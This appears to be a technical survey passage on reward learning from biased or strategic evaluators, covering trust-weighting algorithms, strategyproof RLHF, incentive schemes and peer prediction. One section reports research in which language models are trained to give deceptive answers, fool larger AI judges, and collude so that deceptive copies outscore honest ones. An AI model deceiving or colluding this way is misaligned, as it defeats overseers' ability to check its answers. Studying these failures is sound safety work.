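Ghasemi and Crowley prove this exponential decline on the condition that every honest evaluator has a smaller average audit error than every biased one, by some margin γ. Their bound is

$$W_{\text{bias}}(t) \le \frac{\text{number of biased evaluators}}{\text{number of honest evaluators}}\; e^{-\eta\gamma t}$$

Here *t* has to count audits, because the weights do not change between audits. If *t* counted steps, the exponent would need an extra factor of *p*.

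Multiplying weights in this way is a standard technique for combining experts' predictions. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) applies it to a setting where the learner sees the right answer only when it chooses to request it. In simulations of 50,000 rounds, that learner had only slightly more regret than one that saw every answer, and it made fewer requests over time. ESA instead audits at a fixed rate, even long after its weights have settled.

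### Tests with a biased majority

Ghasemi and Crowley first tried ESA on a 10 × 10 grid. The goal, in a corner, is worth 20; four lava squares in the middle are worth −50; and every other step is worth −0.1. One ordinary square holds "candy". Eight in ten evaluators score the candy 10 and the lava only −1. The mean report for the candy is therefore 7.98 and the median is 10, and agents that used either one headed for the candy. The ESA agent learned to avoid the lava and ignore the candy.

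The audits in this test cover only the lava, where the biased evaluators' error is 49. With η at 0.5, one audit there multiplies their weight by $e^{-24.5}$, which cuts the ratio of biased to honest weight from 4 to about one ten-billionth. The agent learns the truth about the candy, which nobody audits, only because the evaluators who lie about candy also lie about lava. Judging sources instead of single reports therefore corrects the false reward for candy, which would remain if a designer only added a penalty for lava. The weak point is that evaluators who lied about candy but told the truth about lava would keep all their influence.

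The second test uses the simulated hopping robot with its lazy majority. Two of ten evaluators report the true reward, which is roughly forward speed plus 1 for staying upright, and the other eight give a penalty equal to the speed. The average report is about 0.2 minus 0.6 times the speed, so an agent that relies on it will stand still. With ESA, the robot hopped at a speed above 2, about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. Audits can expose the lazy evaluators even when the robot stands still, because they then report 0 instead of 1. At the trust rate used here, 0.05, an error of that size would bring the ratio down to 0.01 after about 120 audits, or 1,200 of the 50,000 steps.

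However, the paper's settings list the true reward as the audit signal, although another passage describes a simpler check on whether the robot moves forward when it exerts itself. With audits on a tenth of the steps, the agent would have seen about 5,000 true rewards. It might have learned to hop from those alone, and Ghasemi and Crowley did not compare ESA with an agent trained only on those rewards. The test shows that the weighting works on a continuous control task, but it is poor evidence that a few simple axioms are enough.

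The remaining tests use a bandit with ten actions, ten evaluators and 5,000 steps. With 80% of evaluators biased, true regret grew linearly for both Dawid and Skene's procedure and a plain average, but sublinearly for ESA. A learner that imitated the majority earned 0.94, against 2.13 for ESA. When Ghasemi and Crowley varied the share of biased evaluators, ESA did slightly worse than the alternatives with no bias. Dawid and Skene's procedure worked very well at 20%, had begun to get worse at 40%, and failed from 60%. ESA kept working at every share, even with noisy audits, though its regret rose with the noise.

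When every evaluator was biased, all the methods failed. Ghasemi and Crowley say that ESA then reduces every weight to zero and falls back on random behaviour, which they call a fail-safe. The algorithm as written cannot do this, because it rescales the weights to add up to 1 after every audit. If all ten evaluators give the same false feedback, each keeps a weight of 0.1 and the agent learns from that feedback. If they give different false feedback, the one with the smallest audit error ends up with nearly all the weight. A real fail-safe would need a separate rule, such as stopping when even the best evaluator does badly in audits.

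Two further bandit tests let the bias change over time. In one, biased evaluators adjusted their bias to keep as much weight as possible, and their bias fell almost to zero. In the other, bias spread between evaluators connected in a network, and ESA shifted weight to those not yet affected. However, when a biased evaluator becomes honest, its weight relative to consistently honest evaluators stops falling but doesn't recover. After 100 audits with an error gap of 1, a biased evaluator's weight is $e^{-50}$ times an honest one's. If the two then swapped roles, their weights would take another 100 audits to become equal. Giving every evaluator a small minimum weight would shorten the delay, but biased evaluators would always keep some influence.

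### Trust that depends on the context

In their paper on contextual social bandits, Ghasemi and Crowley developed CESA-LinUCB for "Jekyll & Hyde" evaluators, who are honest on only some subjects. It combines a contextual form of ESA with LinUCB, a bandit algorithm that predicts each action's reward as a weighted sum of the context's features and favours actions whose reward is still uncertain.

The learner keeps a small model for each evaluator that takes the context and returns a trust score between 0 and 1. An evaluator might have a score of 0.9 on an arithmetic question and 0.1 on a political one. When estimating rewards, the learner weights each report in proportion to the evaluator's trust score in that context. In an audit, the learner checks which evaluators' reports match the truth and adjusts their trust models accordingly.

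The trust models can err through *false trust*, believing an evaluator who is lying in the present context, or *false distrust*, ignoring one who is honest. False trust is much more serious. If the learner keeps believing a liar, the error in its reward estimates never averages out, and its regret grows linearly. Ignoring honest reports only leaves it with less data. If it keeps a share ρ of the trustworthy reports, the main term in its regret is multiplied by $1/\sqrt{\rho}$, so throwing away three quarters of them doubles that term. A learner in doubt about an evaluator should therefore ignore that evaluator's reports, as long as some honest reports remain.

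### The regret bound

With *d* features in each context, *T* steps and an audit rate of *p*, Ghasemi and Crowley bound the true regret, up to logarithmic factors, by

$$\sqrt{\frac{T\,d_{VC}}{p}} + d\sqrt{T} + \epsilon T$$

The first term is the loss from learning whom to trust, and it grows with $d_{VC}$, the VC dimension of the boundary between an evaluator's honest and dishonest contexts. The second is the usual loss from learning the task. The third comes from ε, the amount of bias tolerated in trusted evaluators. With 20 features, a flat boundary ($d_{VC}$ = 20) and audits on 5% of steps, the first two terms are each about 2,000 over 10,000 steps and 20,000 over a million. Together they add about 0.4 to the average loss per step in the shorter run and 0.04 in the longer one, and the third term adds up to ε in either.

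The proof has a gap. It bounds the loss at 1 for each step on which the learner trusts a liar, then treats the reward estimates on all other steps as if they came only from good data. But the lies accepted earlier are still in the data. The result may still hold, because these mistakes become rarer and make up a shrinking share of the data. Reweighting old reports with the latest trust models would also help, but the algorithm weights each report only once, when it arrives.

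Ghasemi and Crowley's upper and lower bounds depend differently on the audit rate *p*, although they also say that the dependence matches and so cannot be improved in general. The lower bound concerns the wait until an audit falls where two mirror-image worlds differ. If they differ everywhere, that takes about 1/*p* steps, or 20 steps when *p* is 5%, however long the run lasts. The corresponding part of the upper bound after *T* steps is $\sqrt{T/p}$, which is 447 after 10,000 steps and 4,472 after a million. Halving *p* doubles the lower bound but raises this part of the upper bound by only 41%.

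The upper bound is probably the loose one. Its proof assumes that a trust model's error rate falls with the square root of the number of audits. But when the labels are correct and the boundary has the assumed form, a suitable learner needs only about $d_{VC}/e$ examples to reach an error rate of *e*, ignoring logarithms, a standard result that *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* uses. With this rate, the first term would become roughly $(d_{VC}/p)\ln T$, or about 5,500 instead of 20,000 over a million steps, and would depend on *p* in the same way as the lower bound.

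### Honest evaluators, liars and yes-men

Ghasemi and Crowley tested CESA-LinUCB in a simulation with 20 features, five actions and ten evaluators. Two evaluators are honest, three are "Jekyll & Hyde" contextual liars who reverse the reward in half of the contexts, and five are yes-men who give every action a score of about 1. Ghasemi and Crowley call this an 80% hostile majority and say it makes the mean and the median adversarial by design.

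That overstates the difficulty. Leave out the noise, assume that the three liars lie in the same contexts, and let $R^*$ be an action's true reward. Where the liars are honest, the mean report is $0.5 + 0.5R^*$, which ranks the actions correctly, because the yes-men add the same amount to every action's average. Where the liars lie, it is

$$0.2R^* + 0.3(1-R^*) + 0.5 = 0.8 - 0.1R^*$$

which ranks them in reverse. The median of ten scores is usually the average of the fifth and sixth. One of these comes from a yes-man and the other is the highest score from anybody else.

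| True reward | Mean, liars honest | Mean, liars lying | Median, liars honest | Median, liars lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

So the mean misranks actions only where the liars lie. The median should do no worse there, since it can't tell the best action from the worst but doesn't prefer the worst. In the experiment, however, the learner that used the median did worse than the one that used the mean, possibly because the program took the higher of the two middle scores. That score is about 1 for every action in every context, so it would give the learner almost no information about which action is better.

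CESA-LinUCB's true regret levelled off near 100, while the regret of both of these learners grew linearly. Its trust in the honest evaluators rose quickly, its trust in the yes-men fell to a low level, and its trust in the contextual liars varied with the context, as it should. In tests with 10 to 100 features, regret rose with the number of features.

The yes-men might be harder to dismiss in a version of the algorithm where an audit returns only a yes-or-no verdict on the action the learner chose. A yes-man passes such an audit whenever the action was good, so yes-men pass half their audits when the learner chooses well half the time, and 95% when it chooses well 95% of the time. As the learner improved, it would therefore regain trust in evaluators who supply no information. Occasionally auditing a random action would keep exposing them.

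The most informative comparison is with a learner that ignores the evaluators and learns from the audits alone. Ghasemi and Crowley include this baseline and say that it isolates the value of the evaluators' reports, but they give no figure for it in their results. A rough calculation suggests that it would be competitive. If audits reveal the true reward, it learns on a share *p* of the steps and has regret of about $d\sqrt{pT}$ on them. Its choices are equally good on the other steps, so its total regret is 1/*p* times as large, or $d\sqrt{T/p}$. With 20 features and audits on 5% of steps, this is about 2.2 times CESA-LinUCB's bound, ignoring logarithms and the tolerance term. The reports would be more valuable with rarer audits and more features, or if an audit could expose a lie without revealing the full reward.

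In the simulation, the trust models didn't settle when the audit rate was below about 1%. Performance improved steeply up to about 5% and then levelled off, so Ghasemi and Crowley conclude that auditing one interaction in 20 is enough. The number of audits probably matters more than the rate. Over 5,000 steps, the length they give for the tests with more features, 1% is 50 audits and 5% is 250. If evaluators' habits don't change, 250 audits should be about as useful in a run of a million steps, where the rate would be 0.025%.

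### What the audits have to cover

All these methods assume that a source's reliability in audits holds everywhere else. CESA-LinUCB relaxes this by letting trust vary with the context, but its proof assumes that audits fall on contexts at random. Real audits tend to fall on whatever is easy to check. Suppose eight of ten evaluators are honest about arithmetic but lie about politics, and the designer can verify only arithmetic. All ten pass every audit, so the trust models have no data from which to predict the lies about politics. Steinhardt and colleagues' manager avoids this problem by rating randomly chosen items of every kind, which works only if the manager can judge them.

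The audits must also be correct. Random errors are tolerable, but a systematic error makes the learner trust the evaluators who share it. This can happen without tampering. A reward model that prefers confident answers will be very certain about some pairs only because one answer sounds more confident. If that model selects the gold questions and supplies the answers, annotators with the same preference will pass. Liu and colleagues suggest having experts review the model's selection, which helps as long as the experts don't share the preference. Ghasemi and Crowley state that their guarantees don't cover corrupted audits.

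Ghasemi and Crowley also argue that random error in the audits can hide only a small bias. If the average size of that error is σ, an exactly truthful evaluator has an average audit error of σ, while an evaluator with a bias of size *b* has an average error of at least *b* − σ. An evaluator with a bias above 2σ therefore always loses influence. The paper concludes that liars must either lose their influence or reduce their bias until they are no longer "effectively adversarial".

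A bias below 2σ can still do harm if the actions are close in value. Suppose each audit is off by 0.5, too high or too low with equal chance, so 2σ is 1. Two actions are worth 1.0 and 0.5, but eight of ten evaluators report 0.6 and 0.9, a bias of 0.4 on each. Their error in any audit is either 0.1 or 0.9, which averages 0.5, the same as a truthful evaluator's. The audits therefore favour neither group on average, and the biased evaluators' influence drifts at random instead of shrinking to zero. They start with 80% of the trust, and whenever they hold more than about 63%, the agent prefers the worse action and loses 0.5 per step.

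Noise in the honest evaluators' scores makes the problem worse. If the audits are exact but honest scores are off by 1 in either direction, an honest evaluator's average error is 1 and a liar's is 0.4. ESA then steadily shifts its trust towards the liars. This case violates the condition that honest evaluators have smaller audit errors than biased ones, but careful liars and erratic honest people are easy to imagine.

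ESA goes wrong because it measures the size of each error but ignores its direction. A learner could instead average each evaluator's signed errors separately for each action, so that an error of +1 cancels one of −1. After 100 audits of one action, an honest evaluator whose scores are off by 1 in a random direction would typically have an average error of about 0.1, while the liars' average would still be 0.4.

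## Evaluators who want different outcomes and answer strategically

An audit requires a correct answer to check feedback against. There may be no correct answer when people judge the tone of a reply or whether a delivery robot should pass their house, so two people who disagree can both be reporting accurately. Some may also misreport their preferences to get the outcome they want, which an audit cannot easily detect.

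### Disagreement and error

In Ghasemi and Crowley's social MDP, a single hidden reward $R^*$ applies to everyone. If two evaluators keep disagreeing after the noise has averaged out, at least one of them is biased. The main alternative gives each of *k* evaluators a reward function of their own and has the learner maximise *average welfare*:

$$W(\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} J_i(\pi)$$

Let $J_i(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ under evaluator *i*'s own reward. Suppose five colleagues share an assistant. Three of them get 0.6 from short replies and 0.4 from long ones, while the other two each get 0.1 from short replies and 0.9 from long ones. Long replies have the higher average welfare, 0.6 against 0.4, although three of the five colleagues prefer short ones.

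In the social MDP, an evaluator is unreliable if their reports depart from $R^*$, whereas under average welfare they are unreliable only if their reports depart from their own reward. An evaluator who honestly reports a reward that differs from $R^*$ is therefore biased in the social MDP but reliable under average welfare. An evaluator who hides an unusual taste and repeats the majority's view distorts average welfare, even if the majority is right about $R^*$.

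The choice between the models depends on the evaluators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' judgment, who provide evidence, and who have authority of their own. OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers took the first view, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". On this view, an annotator who disagreed with the researchers was wrong even on a matter of taste. If annotators have the authority to decide, their sincere preferences cannot be errors.

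Measuring average welfare also requires comparing how strongly different people feel. The Bradley-Terry model estimates this from how consistently each person chooses. Someone who picks the same answer 75% of the time is assigned a reward gap of 1.10 between the two answers, and someone who picks it 95% of the time is assigned a gap of 2.94. An evaluator can therefore gain influence by hiding their doubts and picking their preferred answer more often. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that, under standard training on pooled comparisons, overstating one's preferences by any factor gets an evaluator a better outcome than reporting them honestly. A larger factor always works better, so there is no optimal report.

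Evaluators can also gain by reversing some of their choices. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) traces this to the Borda count, a voting rule that standard training on pooled comparisons implicitly follows. The rule ranks options by how many comparisons they win. Suppose three people rank three answers A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. With one point per win, A gets 8 points, B gets 7 and C gets none. If the two who prefer B falsely rank A last, A drops to 6 points and B wins with 7.

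### One evaluator's lie

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies evaluators who care about the policy that results from their answers. Each evaluator compares *n* fixed pairs, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. A reward is a weighted sum of *d* known features of an action, such as a reply's clarity or length, and each evaluator has their own weights $\theta_i$. An evaluator lies by answering as if their weights were $\tilde\theta_i$ instead.

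A learning method is *strategyproof* if honest answers are at least as good for an evaluator as any lie, whatever the others report:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\text{policy when } i \text{ reports } \theta_i)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\text{policy when } i \text{ reports } \tilde\theta_i)\big]$$

It is *ε-strategyproof* if no lie can gain an evaluator more than ε.

Maximising the average reported reward does not meet this standard. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this with an example in which one evaluator exaggerates the value of a feature that nobody cares about. In an invented version of the example, five people are training a writing assistant. Four of them care only about clarity, with a weight of 0.25. The fifth cares only about mentions of a favourite brand, with a weight of 1. Nobody cares about emoji. Reply A scores 0.99 for clarity and zero for everything else, and reply B scores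 0.1 for brand mentions and 0.995 for emoji.

With honest reports, A has an average welfare of 0.198 and B has 0.02, so the learner picks A. The fifth evaluator gets nothing from A, so they claim to care only about emoji, with a weight of 1. This raises B's reported total to 0.995, just above A's 0.99, and the learner switches to B. The fifth evaluator gains 0.1, but average welfare falls by 90%. Giving B fewer brand mentions and slightly more emoji can bring the loss arbitrarily close to 100%.

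The lie works because the other four have weak preferences. If each had put a weight of 1 on clarity, A's total would be 3.96 and one person could not have outweighed it. This is a worst case, but methods with other goals can also be manipulated. MaxMin-RLHF, for example, maximises the welfare of the worst-off evaluator, and Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example in which an evaluator gets the outcome they want by pretending to be the worst off.

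### The price of strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that any strategyproof method can lose at least (*k* − 1)/*k* in average welfare, where *k* is the number of evaluators and an evaluator's favourite action is worth 1. This bound is 0.8 for five evaluators and 0.99 for a hundred, and more data does not reduce it.

The proof turns a learning method into a voting rule. For any set of ballots, it gives each evaluator a reward of 1 for their first choice, slightly less for their second, and almost nothing for the rest. The action the learning method picks wins the vote. If no evaluator can gain by misreporting rewards, no voter can gain by misreporting a ranking. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a deterministic voting rule with this property and at least three possible winners must be a dictatorship, which always picks the same voter's favourite.

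Suppose five evaluators each have a different favourite but share a second choice worth 0.99 to all of them. Picking it gives an average welfare of 0.99. A dictatorship picks one evaluator's favourite, which is worth 1 to that evaluator and almost nothing to the other four, for an average of about 0.2. A rule with only two possible winners can do even worse, because everyone may dislike both.

For methods that choose at random, the proof relies on a 1978 theorem by Allan Gibbard about voting rules that use only rankings. This step has a gap, because a learning method can also use the strength of evaluators' preferences. Suppose the method picks an evaluator at random and offers them a choice between an even lottery over their top two actions and a lottery with a 90% chance of their favourite and a 10% chance of a random action. Nobody gains by lying, since an evaluator's answers affect only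 their own lottery. In the example, everyone would take the even lottery, which raises average welfare from 0.2 to about 0.6. The bound may still hold for random methods, but proving it would require harder examples, such as evaluators who each have many favourites that nobody else likes.

### Why exaggeration moves a mean but not a median

The theorem allows for any set of actions, but a learner can do better if its actions have a convenient structure. The simplest case is a single feature. Suppose an assistant can set its tone anywhere from −1 (casual) to 1 (formal), and an evaluator with weight θ gets a payoff of θ times that setting. The assistant chooses the extreme with the same sign as the evaluators' combined weight.

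| Reported weights | Mean | Median | Tone by mean | Tone by median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6, −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.3 (honest) | −0.12 | −0.1 | Casual | Casual |
| −0.6, −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 1.0 (the fifth exaggerates) | 0.02 | −0.1 | Formal | Casual |

The fifth evaluator gains 0.6 by exaggerating if the learner uses the mean. Exaggerating doesn't move the median, because the honest report of 0.3 was already above it. The fifth evaluator could shift the median only by reporting a value below −0.1, which could only make the assistant more casual. The median doesn't protect the learner if a majority of evaluators mislead in the same direction.

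Kleine Buening and colleagues extend this to many features with an algorithm called *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*. (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate.) It has four steps:

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each evaluator's comparisons.
2. Around each set, mark out the range of weights that the data leave plausible.
3. Take the median weight for each feature, for every plausible combination of the evaluators' weights.
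4. Choose the policy whose worst-case value over all these medians is highest.

The last step is the pessimistic one. It keeps the learner from relying on a feature whose value the data barely reveal.

### When features can't move independently

The guarantees assume that the average feature values that policies can reach form a *hyperrectangle*, a box with one dimension per feature, so the learner can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. Only the sign of each median matters, so with perfect data the method amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature. A majority vote between two options is strategyproof, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule it out.

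Without this assumption, the median is open to manipulation even when the data are perfect. Suppose the only options are reply A, with 0.5 each of detail and warmth, and reply B, with 0.75 of detail and no warmth. Three evaluators have these weights:

| | Weight on detail | Weight on warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Evaluator 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Evaluator 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The medians are 0.5 and 0.4, so A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.375, and the learner picks A. Evaluator 1 prefers B, which would give it 0.75 compared with 0.7 from A. If it claims not to care about warmth, the median for warmth falls to 0.2, A's score falls to 0.35, and the learner switches to B. Real replies often involve such trade-offs, since a more detailed reply is usually longer.

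### The two bounds

Two bounds describe the algorithm when the box assumption holds. Leaving out constants and logarithms, an evaluator can gain at most

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{d/n}$$

by lying, where $\kappa_i$ is larger the worse the evaluator's comparisons cover the features that any policy might produce. Some gain is possible because estimation error can flip the sign of a median that is close to zero. The comparisons have to cover every policy, and not just the best one, because a lie could push the learner towards any of them. With ten features, the square root is 0.1 for 1,000 comparisons per evaluator and 0.01 for 100,000.

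The loss in average welfare is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}$$

where the second term also has a factor for how well the data cover the best policy. The bound holds if everyone is honest, or if everyone uses a strategy that is at least as good for them as any other, whatever the rest do. With ten features and 100 evaluators, the first term is 0.32. Getting the second term down to the same size takes a million comparisons from each evaluator. Adding evaluators lowers the first term but raises the second.

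The first term covers the difference between the median and the mean, and its proof has a flaw. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that the two converge as the number of evaluators grows. That is true of symmetric distributions but not of lopsided ones. Suppose 60% of people have a weight of −0.1 on formality and 40% have a weight of 0.9. The median stays near −0.1 and the mean near 0.3, however many people the learner asks. Using the median, the learner chooses a casual tone, which gives an average welfare of −0.3, when a formal tone would give 0.3. Because the median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, evaluators gain nothing by exaggerating, but a minority with strong preferences has no protection.

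### Paying in influence

If the truth comes out later, a learner can instead reward accurate evaluators with more influence. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose such a scheme for evaluators who want as much weight as possible. In each round, evaluator *i* reports a probability $\hat p_i$ that one answer is better than another. The system trains on the weighted average of the reports, learns the outcome *z* (1 or 0) from its customers' experience, and updates each weight:

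$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\,\big(1-\alpha(\hat p_i - z)^2\big)$$

With several questions in a round, it uses the average squared error.

The squared error makes honesty pay. If an evaluator believes the probability is *q*, the expected penalty for reporting *p* is proportional to

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is smallest at *p* = *q*. For a belief of 0.6, it is 0.24 for an honest report, 0.28 for a report of 0.8 and 0.40 for a report of 1. Absolute error, which Epistemic Source Alignment uses, would encourage exaggeration here: the expected error is 0.48 for the honest report and 0.40 for a report of 1.

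A badly designed weighting rule can strongly reward lying. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, give the example of a rule that assigns a weight of 1 for an error of up to 0.2, 0.5 for an error of up to 0.5, and 0 for a larger error. An evaluator who believes 0.6 can expect a weight of 0.3 by reporting honestly and 0.6 by reporting 0.8. They also prove that Dawid and Skene's procedure is not truthful, since an evaluator can look more reliable by siding with the majority. In their 2024 model, even the median fails, because evaluators want the system to use their own report and so all move towards a common value, which may be far from what any of them believes.

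Hao and Duan measure regret as the squared error of the weighted average, summed over *T* rounds, minus that of the best single evaluator. With *N* evaluators and a suitable α, it is at most

$$3\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,T\ln N}$$

For five evaluators, this is about 0.12 per round over 500 rounds and 0.012 over 50,000. Suppose one of the five is always right and the others always report 0.5. A plain average then has a squared error of 0.16 in every round, but under Hao and Duan's scheme, each uninformative evaluator's weight falls to about a thousandth of the accurate one's within 500 rounds.

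### Simulations and their limits

The 2024 simulations used summaries of Reddit posts, but the evaluators' preferences and the true outcomes were made up. Regret per round fell towards zero under the new scheme but stayed flat under the average and the median. In the 2026 simulations, the most accurate of five evaluators had over 90% of the weight after 500 rounds. In a version that consults only one evaluator per round, the most accurate one had close to 80% of the weight after 2,500 rounds.

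Hao and Duan also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small, old language model, to tell whether a radio channel was busy, using reports from simulated self-interested sensors. Their scheme had a higher "win rate" than five alternatives, including the median. This measure counts the cases that the trained model got right and the original got wrong, but it doesn't subtract the cases where training introduced a mistake.

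The comparison with Hedge, a standard algorithm that multiplies weights by $e^{-\eta\,\cdot\,\text{squared error}}$, is probably unfair. Hedge rewards exaggeration only slightly. At the learning rate in the simulations, with 50 evaluators, 500 rounds and one question per round, an evaluator whose true belief is 0.6 does best by reporting about 0.604. With 20 questions per round, as in the simulations, the incentive is even smaller. Hedge's regret per round did not fall in the simulations, which suggests that the simulated evaluators exaggerated far more than was in their interest.

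The scheme is limited by its need for the outcome of every round, which means every report must be checked. This is realistic for traffic reports, which a navigation company can later compare with road sensors, but not for most matters of taste. Occasional errors in these checks do little harm. If a share ε of outcomes is wrong, the best lie differs from the truth by at most ε, and average regret rises by at most 2ε.

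The scheme also assumes that evaluators want weight for its own sake. An evaluator who cares about the policy, like those Kleine Buening and colleagues consider, could gain weight by reporting accurately on traffic and then use it to give more influence to a lie about the one road where they want little traffic.

### Paying in money

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, a standard tool in economics, makes lying unprofitable by charging each participant for the loss that their report causes everyone else. In another of Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples, evaluator 1 gets 0.5 from action A and 0.75 from action B, while evaluator 2 gets 0.5 from A and nothing from B. Honest reports lead to A. By claiming that A is worthless, evaluator 1 can switch the choice to B and gain 0.25. Under VCG, however, evaluator 1 would have to pay the 0.5 that evaluator 2 loses, which leaves evaluator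 1 with 0.25 instead of the 0.5 they would get, with no payment, by reporting honestly.

VCG normally requires people to state exact values. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) adapts it to resource allocation problems where people only compare options. Charging evaluators is still awkward. In the example, evaluator 2 answers honestly but owes 0.25, because without them the learner would have chosen B, which is better for evaluator 1. A company could pay everyone a fixed fee to cover such charges, but it would also have to express people's preferences in money. Hao and Duan avoid payments partly because billing is complicated.

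### Peer prediction

When nobody can check an answer, a company can use peer prediction to pay people for how their answers relate to those of others. The simplest form pays one unit whenever two evaluators agree. Suppose both privately think an answer is good in 60% of cases, both think it bad in 20%, and they disagree in the remaining 20%, with each equally likely to be the one who thinks it good. Each evaluator's average pay is then as follows:

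| What the two evaluators do | Pay for agreeing | Pay for agreeing beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| One is honest, the other always says "good" | 0.70 | 0 |
| Both always say "good" | 1.00 | 0 |

If the other evaluator is honest, an evaluator earns the most by being honest too, so mutual honesty is an *equilibrium*, a situation in which neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Both always saying "good" is also an equilibrium, and it pays more even though the answers contain no information. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) points out that in such equilibria, anyone who departs from the shared answer matches nobody and earns nothing. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) notes that honesty is typically not the equilibrium with the highest expected pay.

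Evaluators can end up giving everything the same grade without conspiring. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) considers graders who see an essay's quality on a fine scale but can only report "high" or "low". If other graders become slightly more generous, they are more likely to rate a borderline essay "high", so each grader is better off reporting "high" too. The standard keeps slipping until every essay gets the same grade from everyone.

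The last column of the table shows a common fix, the *correlated agreement* mechanism. It pays each evaluator the rate at which the two evaluators' answers match on the same question, minus the rate at which they match on different questions, which is the rate expected by chance. Two honest evaluators match on 80% of shared questions and on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of unrelated ones, so each earns 0.22. Two who always say "good" match every time on both and earn nothing. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) proves that uninformative answers remain equilibria under this rule but pay zero. If both evaluators swap the two labels, they still earn as much as if they were honest, consistent with Kong and Schoenebeck's result.

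*Carrot and Stick* adapts the idea to comparisons, and each person has to judge only one pair. Someone who says answer A beats answer B earns a bonus if one peer prefers A to a third answer, C, and pays a penalty if another peer prefers B to C. With Bradley-Terry rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, peers prefer A to C 88% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Choosing A therefore earns 0.15 on average, and choosing B loses 0.15. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, and it pays more than any other equilibrium in which everybody follows the same strategy.

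### Peer prediction for language models

Language models don't need money, because a payment can serve as a training reward. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, let several models answer the same question and have another model, the "expert", predict one model's answer before and after seeing another's. The model that supplied the helpful answer scores

$$\log \Pr(\text{target's answer} \mid \text{source's answer}) - \log \Pr(\text{target's answer})$$

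A source scores 0.69 if its answer raises the predicted probability from 0.25 to 0.5, and −0.92 if its answer lowers it from 0.25 to 0.1. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same prior beliefs, honest answers are an equilibrium and no other equilibrium has a higher expected payoff. If prior beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when there are enough models and experts from the same population.

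To test peer prediction in training, the researchers first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. Training the model to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores then restored most of the lost accuracy. The expert had only 135 million parameters, but its scores worked better than the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge.

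A weak expert can be an advantage. Because it can't solve the problem alone, it relies more on the other model's answer, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more. When deceptive models were 5 to 20 times larger than an AI judge, the judge did worse than chance at telling them from honest ones, while peer prediction still worked with experts over 100 times smaller. But the results varied by model and subject. A 360-million-parameter expert scored the honest version of a 3-billion-parameter model above its deceptive version on 80% of questions, while a 3-billion-parameter expert did so for a 7-billion-parameter model on only 44%. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge.

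The proofs cover a single model deceiving on its own, not a group deceiving together. In a test with four copies of Llama and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive copy scored below the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored above them. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest copies still scored higher when two copies were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

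## Advice and example from peers of unknown skill

A learner that receives some true reward of its own can test advice by following it. Suppose nine advisers tell a delivery robot to take route A, one recommends route B, and the robot earns a point for each parcel that arrives on time. Parcels arrive on time 40% of the time on route A and 70% of the time on route B. After 30 trips on each route, B has the better record with a probability of about 99%, and about nine more parcels have arrived late than if the robot had always taken B. The number of advisers who recommended A doesn't affect the test. The impossibility result for dishonest majorities doesn't apply, because the learner sees rewards as well as reports.

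Advisers are still useful because a learner can't try everything. With 1,000 situations and eight possible actions in each, 30 tries of every combination would take 240,000 steps. Good advice shortens the search, so the learner needs to work out which advice is worth trying first.

### When a test could be fatal

Testing is safe only if the learner can recover from a mistake. If route A crosses a bridge that may collapse, the robot can't risk 30 trips to find out.

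*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) studies a learner that can either act or let an adviser act in its place. The adviser never takes a catastrophic action, one that permanently lowers the reward the learner can get. In every situation, it has at least a small probability ε of choosing a nearly optimal action, but it may otherwise be bad at the task.

The learner starts with a list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the adviser behaves. It picks one at random, favoring more probable ones, and follows the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true. After a while, it picks again. The learner takes an action itself only if the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. Such an action can't be catastrophic, because the adviser never takes catastrophic actions. Otherwise the learner lets the adviser act,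 and what the adviser does helps it rule out hypotheses.

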